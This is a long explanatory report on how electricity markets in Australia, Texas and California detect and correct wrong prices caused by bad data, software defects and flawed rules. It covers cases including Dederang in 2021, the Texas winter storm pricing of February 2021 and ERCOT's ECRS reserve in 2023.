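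On 6 August 2020, an administrative law judge proposed a decision in ERCOT's favour. The staff of the Public Utility Commission of Texas supported the judge in *Commission Staff's Reply to Aspire Commodities, LLC's Exceptions* (2020). They considered the rule ambiguous and ERCOT's reading consistent with it. The final decision belonged to the commissioners, whose agenda for 16 October 2020 included the complaint, according to the commission's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2020).

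ERCOT treated its own software errors differently that year. Its board approved corrections to day-ahead prices for 16 to 23 September 2019 because a software error had significantly affected them, according to DC Energy Texas's (2020) complaint about the recalculated bills. On 16 October, ERCOT installed an improvement to its calculation of how much of each plant's output flows over a congested line. Five days later, it discovered that the update contained an error, and it then warned the market in *M-A102419-01 Potential Price Correction* (2019) that prices might change.

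ERCOT's position has some merit. If a wrong reading from any participant could reopen prices, few prices would be final, and a company might have a reason to send bad data on a day when it was losing money. But buyers can't tell where an error came from, and a false $9,000 price costs them the same whatever its source. Aspire also objects that the rule can reward the company that sent the wrong data, if it is selling electricity at the time.

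### Defaults that are safe in one place and harmful in another

The zeros in Queensland were default values, unlike the zero in Texas, which was a reading. Engineers need defaults because telemetry often fails and the engine can't stop whenever a number is missing. Choosing one is hard because the best default depends on the constraint.

In the two-plant example, suppose that the reserve requirement of 100 MW consists of a fixed 40 MW and a variable term that is currently 60 MW. If the engine has no figure for the variable term, the price depends on the default:

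| Value used for the term | Reserve requirement | Price with 120 MW spare | Price with 50 MW spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 40 MW | $50 | $50, although reserve is short |
| 60 MW (correct) | 100 MW | $50 | $1,050 |
| 240 MW | 280 MW | $1,050, although there is enough reserve | $1,050 |

A default value can hide a real shortage if it is too low or create a false one if it is too high. Many engineers would choose the high value for reserve, since buying too much is safer than buying too little. Similarly, assuming that no synchronous generators are running protects the voltage in north Queensland but wastes wind and solar power. A cautious default protects the grid only if the plants can meet the resulting requirement. Plants in Australia could not provide 4,500 MW of fast reserve, so the dispatch engine violated the requirement, and the main effect of the extra caution was a very high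 price.

Shared terms make this worse because the same default is used in many constraints. A default of 1,100 adds 1,100 MW in one constraint and 4,400 MW in another that multiplies it by four. If a constraint subtracts the term, the same default lowers the requirement. Engineers therefore have to check a default in every constraint that uses it, including any added later.

AEMO has since changed its defaults to what it calls reasonable worst-case values. This limits the damage from missing data or another coding error of the same kind, but it could also make such an error harder to notice. On 10 August 2022, staff saw within minutes that something was wrong because the requirements were absurd, whereas a few hundred megawatts of unnecessary reserve might have gone unnoticed for weeks.

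Using the last good value instead of a fixed default avoids absurd numbers, but it can still hide a failure. In January 2019, the German controller was in effect using the last good value for 44 hours. With either method, it would help to show operators how many substitute values each run uses. Individual meters fail at different times, so if dozens of constraints switch to substitute values in the same run, the likely cause is a fault in the software or in a shared data feed.

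### California's new day-ahead market, May 2026

The California operator CAISO made a much larger change on 1 May 2026, when it opened its day-ahead market to PacifiCorp, a utility with two grid areas in the western US, and introduced several new reserve products. CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance May Report* (2026) calls the launch successful and stable. It also lists 13 issues from the first month, at least one of which CAISO doesn't regard as a fault.

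The main errors that affected prices were these, as CAISO describes them in the May report, in CAISO's *Market Update* (2026) of 14 May and in its meeting minutes of 11 June:

| Fault | CAISO's explanation | Dates affected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong limits on transfers between grid areas | Data input error | Night of 30 April to 1 May |
| Different limits for the same connection in the day-ahead and real-time markets | Data input error | 1 May to 1 June |
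| Wrong factors for the location of demand | Data input error | From 18 May, still open on 11 June |
| Emissions areas that didn't match the grid areas | Software defect | 1 to 2 May |
| A requirement of 0.1 MW for flexible capacity | Software defect | 1 to 3 May |
| Reserves not properly counted on connections to other grids | Software defect | 2 to 3 May and 9 to 18 May |
| Faulty price calculation for one grid area | Software defect | 23 May to 1 June |

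The 0.1 MW requirement led to the opposite of what happened in Australia. CAISO's real-time market buys flexible capacity for many western grids together. This capacity is room that plants keep to raise or lower their output as conditions change. With a requirement of almost zero, the grid appeared to have far more flexible capacity than it needed, and the price became negative.

This case also shows that bad data and bad code can be hard to tell apart. CAISO attributes the error to a software defect, although it looks like a data error because the real-time market read in a wrong number. The people who maintain the input data therefore could not have prevented it by checking their own work. Operators see only the wrong requirement, and someone has to trace its source before they know whom to call.

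Other defects gave the engine wrong limits on what plants could do. It awarded reserve to solar farms in hours when the sun wasn't shining, which made the grid look better supplied than it was. It also understated what some batteries could do. One of the new products pays for the ability to reduce supply, which a battery can do by charging. The software wrongly set the lower limit of some batteries to zero or to their existing charging level, so they couldn't sell this ability even when they had room to charge. CAISO was still waiting for the fix when it published the report on 24 June.

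Some of the faults affected only payments. On 31 May, CAISO's uplift payments, which cover plants' losses, came to $1.2 million for the day-ahead market, compared with $3.15 million for the whole month. The software had set the cost of negatively priced offers to zero. A plant that offers at −$20 per MWh is willing to pay to keep running, so counting its cost as zero makes its loss look $20 per MWh larger. Because of another defect, the software included the engine's penalty prices when it calculated plants' costs.

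CAISO, unlike AEMO, found some of its faults in a trial before the market opened. Its *EDAM Activation Known Issues* (2026) lists six faults in the billing software, including several from that trial. Three of the six occurred frequently, including one that counted some quantities twice. CAISO launched anyway and planned to correct the bills back to 1 May. Launching with known faults is easier to defend for billing than for dispatch, because an operator can recalculate a bill months later but can't change what the plants did.

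Staff also spent more time checking results before publishing them. In May, CAISO posted day-ahead results by the 13:00 deadline on 61 percent of days, down from 77 percent in April, and attributes the drop to additional validation. Late results are inconvenient for plant owners who need to plan the next day, but they are much better than an hour like the one in Australia, when the first people to see the wrong results were already trading on them.

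CAISO also gave itself more time to correct published prices. From 1 May, it can correct day-ahead prices for up to ten business days instead of three, and from 6 May, it can correct real-time prices for up to ten business days instead of five. Each extension lasts 180 days, until about the end of October 2026. CAISO's list of known issues from 5 May still gave three days for its own area and ten only for PacifiCorp's, but the slides of 14 May don't distinguish between the two areas.

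The ten days are useful only if somebody finds the fault. On 14 May, CAISO reported that a limit on a connection between grids had been wrong from 1 to 5 May. By 11 June, it had reported the same kind of error for 1 May to 1 June and traced it to a limit that differed between the day-ahead and real-time markets. The limit looked plausible in each market, so a check of either one alone could easily have missed the error.

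## How wrong prices are found and corrected

To correct a wrong price, someone has to notice the error, trace its cause and work out what the price should have been, usually against a deadline. In Australia, a program flags suspicious prices at once, and staff have half an hour to reject them. California currently allows up to ten business days. In Texas, real-time prices become final after two business days, and any later correction needs the approval of the grid operator's board.

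### Australia's automatic review

Staff can't study every set of prices that Australia's dispatch engine produces, so a program compares each set with the previous one and flags large changes. AEMO's *Automated procedures for identifying intervals subject to review* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. The program compares each region's energy price with the price five minutes earlier. If both are above A$20 per MWh, ignoring minus signs, the change counts as large when it is more than three times the smaller price. If either is A$20 or less, the change has to exceed A$60. Tasmania has higher thresholds of four times and A$80.
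2. The program also compares the planned flows between regions. The thresholds range from 100 MW on the smallest links to 500 MW between Victoria and New South Wales.
3. If a region's price and a flow into or out of it both change by more than the thresholds, the interval is "subject to review", and an automatic notice tells the market that the price isn't firm. For a region cut off from the others, the price change is enough.
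4. Later intervals are also under review until staff decide on the first one or 30 minutes have passed since it began.
5. If staff find that an input to the engine was manifestly incorrect, they reject the prices, and the prices from the latest interval that was not under review replace them. Otherwise the original prices become firm.

For example, a rise from A$50 to A$210 passes the price test because the change of A$160 is 3.2 times the smaller price, while a rise to A$190 doesn't pass because the change is only 2.8 times the smaller price.

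At the last step, staff can't reject a price just because it looks odd, and the price stands automatically if they make no decision within 30 minutes.

### Dederang, 17 June 2021

At 11:00 on 17 June 2021, AEMO allowed the network company AusNet Services to replace metering equipment on the transformers at Dederang, a substation in Victoria. The work was supposed to affect one piece of equipment at a time. Alarms for suspect readings went off at about 12:10, and AEMO's staff manually replaced some of the values. Other readings from the same group of transformers were then intermittently wrong, and the dispatch engine used those wrong readings.

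One of the engine's constraints protects a Dederang transformer from overload. With the false readings, the engine could not satisfy its constraints, and penalties drove up the price. AEMO's *Report on Manifestly Incorrect Input that affected dispatch* (2021) gives the results:

| Interval ending | Original price in Victoria | Original price in New South Wales | Planned flow from Victoria to New South Wales | Prices replaced at |
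|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:10 | A$184.88 | A$57.37 | −11 MW | Not replaced |
| 12:15 | A$204.13 | A$37.84 | 29 MW | 12:34 |
| 12:20 | A$15,000.01 | A$38.06 | 113 MW | 12:35 |
| 12:25 | A$1,398,663.37 | −A$84.98 | 307 MW | 12:41 |
| 12:30 | A$15,515.03 | −A$1,000.00 | 548 MW | 12:46 |

Nobody would have had to pay A$1.4 million per MWh, because AEMO's system revises any price above the market cap before publication. But the engine's orders were real, and they were sending more and more power from Victoria, where the price indicated an extreme shortage, to New South Wales, where the price was negative.

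Staff had already replaced the megawatt values, and at 12:29 they manually replaced the remaining ones, which measured reactive power. The interval ending at 12:30 was already under way, so the first unaffected result was for 12:35. AEMO replaced all energy and reserve prices for the four affected intervals with those from 12:10, and did so for the first interval about six minutes before the deadline. It accepted the prices of the next six intervals, which were also under review.

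The program only just caught the error. At 12:20, the price in Victoria was more than 70 times what it had been five minutes earlier, but an interval also needed a large change in flow to be flagged. The flow between Victoria and South Australia had changed by 153 MW, above the 150 MW threshold. The program had also flagged 12:15, because the flow on a link between Queensland and New South Wales had changed by 80.5 MW, above that link's 80 MW threshold. AEMO isn't sure that the bad readings were related to that flag.

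### False alarms and missed errors

Most flags are false alarms. In 2020 the program flagged 376 intervals, about one a day, and none contained a wrong input, according to AEMO's *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Dispatch Intervals Subject to Review* (2021). About 40 percent of the flags occurred because generators changed their offers, which shifted the flow between Victoria and South Australia. When a wind farm's owner changes the offer price for its output from negative to positive, the market price and the flow can change as abruptly as they would after a data error.

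Another 30 percent came from negative prices and the small Terranora link between Queensland and New South Wales. Power lines lose some energy as heat, and at a negative price the engine counts energy use as a benefit. It therefore chose flows that increased the losses, and the flow on the link swung by 80 MW or more.

AEMO's *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Trading Intervals Subject to Review* (2022) lists 616 flagged intervals for 2021, five of which had wrong inputs. Staff correctly rejected two of the five, both on 17 June, and wrongly accepted the other three. The paper counts only two of the four Dederang intervals, probably because the other two were under review only as a result of the first flags.

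Two of the wrongly accepted intervals were on 24 January, after a loss of SCADA data. At 16:35 Queensland's price rose from A$427 to A$2,173, which triggered a flag. Five minutes later it reached A$15,000.01 without triggering another, because the flow on the main link to New South Wales had changed by only 23 MW. The third error was on 27 January, when an accidentally disabled protection scheme on the cable to Tasmania raised the price there from A$34 to A$1,279.

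In these cases, the program flagged the wrong prices and staff accepted them. Five errors are too few to measure how well staff judge. But when fewer than one flag in a hundred points to a real error, accepting the price is nearly always right, and it becomes easy to accept a wrong one. Companies in the market also learn very little from a notice that a price is under review if the price nearly always stands.

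AEMO responded by raising two flow thresholds from July 2022, to 100 MW on Terranora and 300 MW between Victoria and South Australia. It expected little extra risk of missing errors. However, based on the flows in AEMO's incident report, none of the four Dederang intervals would have crossed the new thresholds, so the price check would not have helped staff find the error. They might well have found it anyway, because alarms on the meters had already alerted them that day.

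Shell Energy suggested raising the threshold for the cable to Tasmania too, from 190 to 220 MW. AEMO's *Amendment of Automated Procedures for Determining a Manifestly Incorrect Input Consultation* (2021) rejects this because the program had caught a real error there in 2019 that the higher threshold would have missed. The same reasoning would have counted against the change for South Australia, although 172 false alarms in one year were a strong argument for it.

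The program had not flagged the false reserve requirements of 10 August 2022. On 5 July 2023, AEMO (2023) published its decision to add reserve triggers, which took effect that December. The triggers use the amount of reserve the engine has to buy instead of the reserve's price. An interval is subject to review if any region's requirement for any type of reserve exceeds 500 MW. A requirement above 4,500 MW, like the one in August 2022, would set off the flag in the first interval.

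The new trigger soon caused false alarms of its own. When some lines are out of service, the largest loss that reserve has to cover can be the loss of a link between two regions, and those links now regularly carry more than 800 MW. During line outages in March and April 2026, real requirements stayed above 500 MW for long periods. AEMO had sent 6,650 automatic notices by 7 April, or about 70 a day since the start of the year, according to its *Amendment of FCAS Thresholds in Automated Procedures Expedited Consultation* (2026). After industry complaints, AEMO raised the threshold to 1,000 MW on 28 April.

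A fixed threshold will keep having this problem as the grid changes. AEMO's *Amendment of Trigger Thresholds in Automated Procedures Consultation* (2026), which ended with a determination on 23 September, also covered temporary thresholds for abnormal conditions. These could keep a planned outage from triggering too many notices, but someone would have to set them before the outage and remove them afterwards.

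### Copying a price or recalculating it

Copying the last good price is quick and doesn't require anyone to know the correct inputs, but the copied price's accuracy depends on how much conditions have changed since. At Dederang the copied prices were at most 20 minutes old, which is tolerable.

Replacing a wrong price with the one from the previous interval works less well for long errors. In AEMO's separate Western Australian market, a new version of the engine went live on 2 May 2024 with a bug that made a storage constraint default to zero. AEMO replaced each affected interval with the one before it (AEMO, 2024). One stretch that evening lasted 30 intervals, so a price carried forward this way would have been two and a half hours old by the end.

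Recalculation gives a more accurate result if the correct inputs are available. AEMO (2025) reran the affected intervals with corrected inputs after constraints in Western Australia were misclassified on 20 January 2025. Finding an error can take a long time. AEMO (2024) determined that incorrect rooftop solar figures had affected 992 intervals in the same market, or nearly 83 hours in total. It then gave the control room tools to see how the software calculates the solar figure.

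### What Texas requires for a correction

Texas has stricter conditions. ERCOT can correct real-time prices itself until 16:00 on the second business day. After that, the board can review prices only if ERCOT notifies the market within 30 days of the day in question. It must also be possible to determine accurate prices, so copying an old price is not enough. The Public Utility Commission of Texas can still order corrections where other law allows it.

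Finally, the error has to make a large enough difference to at least one market participant's statement for that day. The change must be more than 2 percent and more than $20,000, or more than 20 percent and more than $2,000. The smallest change that qualifies therefore depends on the size of the original statement:

| Original statement for the day | The change has to exceed |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | $2,000, or 40 percent |
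| $50,000 | $10,000, or 20 percent |
| $500,000 | $20,000, or 4 percent |
| $5 million | $100,000, or 2 percent |

The two tests protect small companies as well as large ones. Their weakness is that they apply to one participant and one day at a time, so an error that costs 500 companies $1,900 each doesn't qualify for correction, even though the total is $950,000.

On 14 October 2025, ERCOT control room staff saw an abnormal spike in an external demand forecast and switched to ERCOT's internal one. A bug kept the switch from taking effect, so the dispatch engine continued to use the external forecast (Drake, 2025, *Market Price Correction*). Prices were high across the system from 20:10 to 20:15 and wrong until 21:15. ERCOT discovered the error nine days later, when the prices were already final. The error was large enough for 18 participants to pass the first test for a correction and three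 to pass the second, and in December staff asked the board to approve one. A display showing which forecast the engine was using might have revealed the failure that evening.

In the day-ahead market for 27 June 2025, a software fault set the limit on one part of the network to 9,999 MW instead of 431 MW, effectively removing it. Another request to the board, also titled *Market Price Correction* (Drake, 2025), puts the largest effect on any participant at about $26,500. ERCOT found the error after 11 days but didn't notify the market until 25 July, two days before the deadline.

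### How the deadline and the size test work in practice

Notifying the market a few days late can make some wrong prices impossible to correct. From 17 December 2025 to 29 January 2026, ERCOT's engine failed to use the measured output of qualifying facilities, certain small renewable and cogeneration plants, as their schedules. ERCOT's *Potential Price Correction* (2026) notified the market on 5 February, so corrections could go back only to 6 January. The board could not correct prices for the first 20 of the 44 affected days, whatever the error had cost. If ERCOT had sent the notice on 29 January, the day it fixed the defect, corrections could have covered another seven days.

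ERCOT can send a *Potential Price Correction* notice before it finishes its analysis, so it has little reason to wait. It has sent one while still investigating whether the prices were wrong. But its second such notice of February 2026, about a fault that left out a price adder, came 28 days after the first affected day.

Five of the 24 days still open to review passed the size test. On 1 June, the board approved corrections for 10, 22, 24, 25 and 26 January, according to ERCOT (2026). The largest effect on any participant was about $74,000, on 25 January. No participant's statement changed by more than $2,446 on 26 January, but the day qualified because one statement changed by 96 percent. On 17 June, more than five months after the first of these days, ERCOT's *Board-Approved Price Correction* (2026) announced the recalculation of the bills.

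The defect that wrongly set some customers' reserve readings to zero from 29 April to 19 May 2026 led to no correction. ERCOT's *Impact Analysis* (2026) concludes that no participant passed either test on any of the 21 days. The tests apply to each day separately, so a participant with a daily statement of $100,000 could lose $19,000 every day for three weeks, almost $400,000 altogether, without qualifying. Adding up the effects of one defect over all its days would be fairer, since the participant loses the same amount whether the days are counted separately or together.

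In two other cases in 2026, ERCOT left prices unchanged because it could not work out what they should have been. From 1 to 7 February, software calculated limits for the day-ahead market using the previous week's network model. ERCOT's *Impacts to Generic Transmission Constraint Limits in the Day-Ahead Market* (2026) says that ERCOT can't accurately recreate the necessary inputs. On 18 March, the real-time engine used outdated network data from 00:00 to 00:10, and ERCOT's *Stale Shift Factors and Constraints in SCED* (2026) gives the same reason for not correcting the prices.

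Saving the inputs of every run wouldn't by itself solve this, because the saved inputs would be wrong. On 10 August 2022, AEMO could calculate the right prices because its inputs were correct and only the code was faulty. To recalculate prices after a data error, an operator also has to keep the correct data separately from what the engine used. For the ten minutes on 18 March, the price from just before midnight would probably have been a better estimate than the published one, but the Texas rules require an accurate price.

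### What a correction can't undo

A correction changes bills, but by then plants and customers have already acted on the original price or order. Suppose a Victorian gas plant with costs of A$300 per MWh had produced an extra 100 MW for the 15 minutes to 12:30 on 17 June 2021. Those 25 MWh would have cost A$7,500 to produce and earned A$4,622 at the replacement price of A$184.88. Australian rules let participants affected by such an error apply for compensation, but the rulings on the August 2022 error showed that this may not cover output an owner withdrew because of a false price.

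Customers who respond to prices can also lose out. A factory that stops a production line because electricity appears to cost A$15,000 per MWh loses the goods it would have made. When the operator later lowers the price, the factory gets no refund because it didn't use the electricity, and it can't go back and run the line at the lower price.

Correcting a price does not undo trades that companies made with each other because of the wrong one. Someone who buys an electricity future because the spot price has jumped still owns it after the correction, and the seller keeps the money. A correction can also leave a company with a deal it would not have made. In the Texas day-ahead market for 27 June 2025, for example, a plant behind the part of the network that mistakenly had no limit might have offered power at $25 and sold it at $30. If the corrected local price were $10, the plant would have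 sold below its offer and would need another rule to make up the loss.

### Accuracy or certainty

The argument for correcting wrong prices is that a price caused by a bad reading or a bug serves no purpose. It transfers money between buyers and sellers who had no part in the error, and it can reward a plant for producing power nobody needed. The operator also has less reason to find its mistakes if wrong prices stand.

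Those who favor keeping published prices final point out that people have to act on the published price because it is the only one they have. A retailer that has already billed its customers may not be able to pass on a correction months later. Even when a price turns out to be right, companies don't know what they will be paid while the interval is under review, which is partly why AEMO wanted fewer false alarms. After a large event, a correction can bankrupt companies that relied on the original prices. This risk was part of the dispute when Texas regulators refused to change prices from the February 2021 storm.

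Officials also disagree about which price corrections are acceptable. According to RTO Insider's *Texas PUC Overturns ALJ on Price Corrections*, the state's commissioners denied market participants' complaints about ERCOT's corrections and rejected an administrative law judge's decision in the dispute.

The two aims conflict much less when the operator finds the error quickly. Within half an hour, few bills have gone out and most companies still know that the price is provisional, so even a rough replacement does little harm. After five months, even an accurate correction can upset many arrangements. Operators therefore have good reason to spend more on finding errors early than on longer correction periods. For example, an operator could rerun each day's intervals overnight with independently stored data. In Texas, this would leave at least a full business day to correct the price without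 going to the board.

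## When market rules or people set the wrong scarcity price

A dispatch engine can produce a misleading price even when every meter reading is right and the software has no bugs. It applies the rules and instructions that people give it, and a badly designed rule or a mistaken instruction can make electricity look scarce or plentiful when it isn't. Checks for bad data and faulty code don't catch these errors. In February 2021, the Texas price was too low while much of the state had no power, then too high after the power came back. In 2023, a new type of reserve led to a dispute over whether a summer of price spikes in Texas reflected any real shortage.

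### Low prices in a blackout, 15 February 2021

ERCOT began load shedding at about 01:20 on Monday 15 February 2021, as extreme cold shut down power plants across Texas and sharply increased demand for heating. The frequency fell to 59.302 Hz and stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. At the worst point, 52,277 MW of generation, nearly half of installed capacity, was out of service, and ERCOT had ordered cuts of up to 20,000 MW. These figures come from an ERCOT presentation. Chevron Phillips Chemical (2021), a large electricity user, attached it to a complaint about its power costs, along with the regulator's orders and the market monitor's letters.

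The price should have been at the cap of $9,000 per MWh, but at times that day it was as low as $1,200. Disconnected customers drop out of the metered demand, as in the two-plant example, and ERCOT was also holding some capacity in reserve to keep the grid stable. Chief Justice Hecht (2024) wrote in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* that ERCOT believed its pricing formula treated this reserve as a sign that load shedding had ended. The formula lowers the price as reserve grows, so disconnecting more customers to protect the reserve made electricity appear less scarce.

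Much the same thing had happened in Texas in February 2011. This time ERCOT noticed the low prices within hours and told the state's regulator, the Public Utility Commission. The commission can override the rules ERCOT uses to calculate prices, and it held an emergency meeting that evening. It reasoned that "if customer load is being shed, scarcity is at its maximum" and ordered ERCOT to include the disconnected demand in its scarcity prices.

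ERCOT carried out the order by hand. It already had a pricing run that adjusted for some emergency actions, but this run apparently had no input for load shedding. Staff therefore entered the disconnected megawatts in a field meant for blocks of customers that switch between the Texas grid and a neighbouring one. The run calculated a price of $9,000, as if the disconnected customers were still drawing power. ERCOT announced the change at 23:08, almost 22 hours after the first cuts. The commission's order also required ERCOT to correct the earlier prices, but a second order the next day withdrew that part, so the low prices from the first day stood.

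The market monitor, Potomac Economics, supported the order. Texas doesn't pay plants simply for being available, so their owners rely on high prices during shortages to justify building and maintaining the plants. A high price also gives large customers a reason to use less power. Its immediate effect on supply is harder to see, because a frozen plant can't run at any price. ERCOT's timeline shows no net gain in generation on 16 February, the first full day at $9,000, because some plants failed as others returned. But more plants might have stopped without the high price.

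### A lower cap that could have been higher

The same order stopped another rule from backfiring. Texas limits how much customers pay in a year with many shortages, based on what a hypothetical gas plant would have earned since January. Once that figure reached $315,000 per MW, the price cap was supposed to fall from $9,000 to a "low" cap, the greater of $2,000 or 50 times the price of natural gas.

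Gas was so expensive during the storm that the second figure could have exceeded $9,000, which happens when gas costs more than $180 per million British thermal units. The average price in 2023 was $2.22. The rule was meant to protect customers, but it could have raised the cap when they had already paid generators an exceptional amount.

ERCOT warned the commission that the threshold was close, and the commission suspended the low cap before it took effect. The threshold would have mattered, because by 4 March the hypothetical plant had earned about $707,600, compared with a previous record of about $150,000 for the whole of 2019, as Watson (2021) reported for S&P Global. The rule linked the cap to the gas price without limiting how far the cap could rise. ERCOT and the commission caught the problem in time because they could calculate the outcome in advance, whereas the low prices earlier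 that day became obvious only when they appeared.

### $9,000 after the power came back

The order solved the first problem but did not clearly state when the high price should end:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 February, about 01:20 | ERCOT began load shedding |
| 15 February, by 23:08 | ERCOT entered the disconnected demand by hand, and the price went to $9,000 |
| 17 February, 23:55 | ERCOT withdrew the last load-shedding instruction |
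| 18 February, 01:05 | ERCOT announced that it had finished restoring the load it had ordered disconnected |
| 19 February, about 09:00 | ERCOT left its highest emergency level, and the $9,000 price ended |

The price therefore stayed at $9,000 for about 33 hours after load shedding ended, although the monitor and most later accounts give 32. It indicated an extreme shortage even though the grid had plenty of spare capacity. Chevron Phillips Chemical says that reserves exceeded 10,000 MW at various times on 18 February.

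ERCOT's notice of 15 February could support either decision. In it, ERCOT tied the adjustment to periods in which it "has directed firm Load shed" and set the adjustment's size equal to the megawatts disconnected. By that definition, the adjustment should have dropped to zero just before midnight on 17 February. But ERCOT also stated in the notice that the change would continue until the commission directed otherwise, and the commission gave no such direction that night.

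ERCOT also had operational reasons for caution. It had told the market that it would stay in an emergency state until the morning of 19 February. Some customers still had no power because of ice damage or because crews had to reconnect them by hand, and large industrial sites had yet to return. ERCOT had lost almost half its generation and understandably wanted plants to stay online through another cold night. The monitor accepted that generators could have understood the high price as an instruction to keep running.

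But paying $9,000 per MWh for all electricity is an expensive way to keep plants running. The monitor said it would not oppose a guarantee that covered any operating costs a plant couldn't recover at the corrected price. A plant with costs of $300 per MWh that earned $100 from the market would receive another $200. At a price of $9,000, it earns $8,700 more than its costs, and so does every similar plant that would have run anyway.

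According to a statement by Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, the monitor told ERCOT on Thursday 18 February that the price was wrong, and ERCOT ignored its recommendation. The monitor could not change the price itself. ERCOT could have removed the adjustment, and the commission could have ordered it to, but neither did so that day.

### What the $16 billion means

On 4 March, the monitor told the commission that the extended high price had added $16 billion to the cost of ERCOT's market. Supplying 54,000 MW for 33 hours at $9,000 costs about that much, so the figure treats practically all the electricity as if someone had bought it at the real-time price. Many companies had their own plants or had bought power in advance. A week later, the monitor estimated how much ERCOT's bills would change if the commission followed its advice:

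| Part of the correction | Net change in bills |
|---|---|
| Energy that companies bought or sold in real time | $3.2 billion |
| Payments to plants for energy they did not produce | $1 billion |
| Reserve prices above $9,000 | $0.9 billion |
| Total | $5.1 billion |

The second row comes from a rule that normally makes sense. When the price is higher than a plant's costs but the operator doesn't need its full output, the plant gives up profit by following its orders, so ERCOT pays it that lost profit. In the two-plant example with 880 MW of demand, plant B has 120 MW idle and offers energy at $50. If someone sets the price at $9,000, plant B misses out on $8,950 for each megawatt-hour it doesn't produce. Covering that would cost $1,074,000 an hour, even though the grid has no shortage.

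ERCOT spreads the cost of these payments over all buyers, including those that had already bought all the energy they needed. The monitor considered the payments more harmful than the larger sum in the first row because a careful company could not protect itself against them.

The third row has a separate cause and includes days when ERCOT was still shedding load. Reserve prices had no effective cap, and Patrick put the highest at $24,000 per MWh. The monitor objected that reserve can't be worth more than the energy it protects. The software could produce such prices even though neither ERCOT's rules nor the commission's orders required them.

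Retailers that had to buy power at real-time prices and sell it to households at fixed rates were in the worst position. The head of one Texas retailer wrote to the commission that the pricing failure had pushed the market "to the brink of collapse", according to KERA News' *ERCOT Overcharged Power Companies $16 Billion For Electricity During Winter Freeze* (2021).

### Why the regulator refused to change the prices

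The commission declined to correct the prices on 5 March, one day after the monitor's letter. Its chairman, Arthur D'Andrea, called it "nearly impossible to unscramble this sort of egg". He said companies had acted on the published prices and would have done "all sorts of things" differently at other prices.

D'Andrea's more specific concern was that ERCOT's bills were only a small part of the trade that depended on its prices. Futures for the period were due to settle at 16:00 that day. Suppose a city had feared high prices and bought a contract that paid it when the ERCOT price rose. Correcting ERCOT's price after the contract settled would lower the city's power bill, but the seller would already have paid out on the uncorrected price. If the city had instead sold such a contract and covered it with its own power plant, the correction would cut the plant's income but not the city's loss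 on the contract. D'Andrea warned that regulators might think they were protecting consumers and end up "bankrupting a co-op or a city".

The monitor partly accepted this argument. On 11 March, it wrote that settled futures had made the consequences of a correction harder to predict. It still recommended correcting all the prices, but asked the commission at least to cap reserve prices and cancel payments for energy that plants hadn't produced. These changes would have left the energy price and nearly all the futures contracts untouched. This compromise answers much of D'Andrea's objection, because the companies paying these charges had not been able to insure against them.

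Delay had made the decision harder, because changing the price on 18 February would have left no later hours to correct. On 12 March, the commission gave companies six months instead of ten days to dispute their bills. On 15 March, the state Senate passed a bill to require new prices for the 33 hours, but it met resistance in the House, whose speaker opposed repricing.

### What the courts decided

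Luminant, a company that buys and sells power, challenged the commission's orders of 15 and 16 February. It claimed a net loss of $1 billion from buying power at $9,000. The main legal question was whether the commission had the authority to raise the price. Texas law favours competition over regulation "to the greatest extent feasible" but gives the commission complete authority over ERCOT.

In *Luminant Energy Company LLC v. Public Utility Commission of Texas* (2023), the Texas Court of Appeals, Third District, ruled for Luminant, holding that the law did not allow the commission to set prices in this way. The Texas Supreme Court reversed on 14 June 2024. Hecht wrote for the court that the legislature had also wanted reliable electricity and had recognised that competition might sometimes have to yield. The court also held that the commission had broadly followed the procedure for emergency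 rules, although it had not filed the orders for official publication. The commission had posted the orders online at once, and they would have expired before they could be formally published.

The court declined to decide whether the higher price had helped. It left that judgement to the commission because judges lack the expertise to manage an electricity market. On the same day, the court reversed a ruling against a commission order that set prices at the maximum in extreme weather, as TCJL reports.

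These rulings confirm that the commission could order the $9,000 price. Luminant's case concerned whether the orders were valid, not whether ERCOT had followed them after load shedding ended. Hecht also disagreed with the claim that the charges could not be undone. In deciding that Luminant had the right to sue, he noted that ERCOT's rules allow it to recalculate bills for the whole market and that it had done so shortly before the storm. A correction was therefore possible, but this doesn't answer D'Andrea's point about contracts outside ERCOT's market.

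Since September 2023, Texas law has generally required the commission's instructions to ERCOT to come from a formal case, a new rule or a written decision by a majority of commissioners. The commission can give spoken orders in an emergency, but it has to set criteria for using them. The law makes it easier to establish who ordered what, but it would not have prevented the dispute over 18 February, because the order that night was already in writing. A sentence in that order ending the adjustment when ERCOT withdrew its last load-shedding instruction would have helped more.

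### Reserve that the engine could not use

In June 2023, ERCOT introduced the ERCOT Contingency Reserve Service (ECRS), its first new type of reserve in more than 20 years. ERCOT meant it to cover steep changes in wind and solar output as well as the usual sudden losses and forecast errors. The service almost doubled the amount of reserve that could respond within ten minutes, according to Potomac Economics' *2023 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2024).

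The dispatch engine couldn't use this capacity for energy until an operator released it. In the two-plant example, suppose the grid needs 100 MW of reserve but the operator sets aside 200 MW on plant B. The engine can then use 600 MW from A and 200 MW from B. If demand is 850 MW, the engine is 50 MW short and sets the price at the cap, which was $5,000 in 2023. AGC can cover the gap for a while. Yet the grid has 150 MW more capacity than demand, which exceeds the 100 MW of reserve it needs. If the operator releases the capacity on B, the engine orders 250 MW from B and the price is $50.

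This resembles the false shortage in Texas in May 2019, when the engine received zeros for a company's plants. In 2023, however, the market rules kept the engine from using the capacity. The telemetry was correct, so no data filter would have flagged an error.

Potomac Economics estimates that ECRS doubled average real-time energy prices from June to December 2023 and added more than $12 billion to market costs by the end of November. It calculated this by rerunning the dispatch with 75 percent of the withheld capacity available. It also found that gas was 62 percent cheaper than in 2022, but the average electricity price fell by only about 13 percent.

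The older price adder, which rose when actual reserve ran low, contributed only about $1 per MWh in 2023, or roughly 2 percent of the average price. It should have been much larger if real reserve shortages had caused the summer's price spikes. Its small size also supports the monitor's view that the engine was running out of capacity it could use while the grid as a whole still had enough.

### The dispute over what it cost

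ERCOT replied that claims of an $8 billion to $12 billion cost to consumers were "absolutely false". In a statement last updated in July 2024, it pointed out that companies buy most electricity well in advance. It put the cost of buying ECRS in 2023 at $669 million and blamed much of the rise in summer prices on extreme heat and higher demand.

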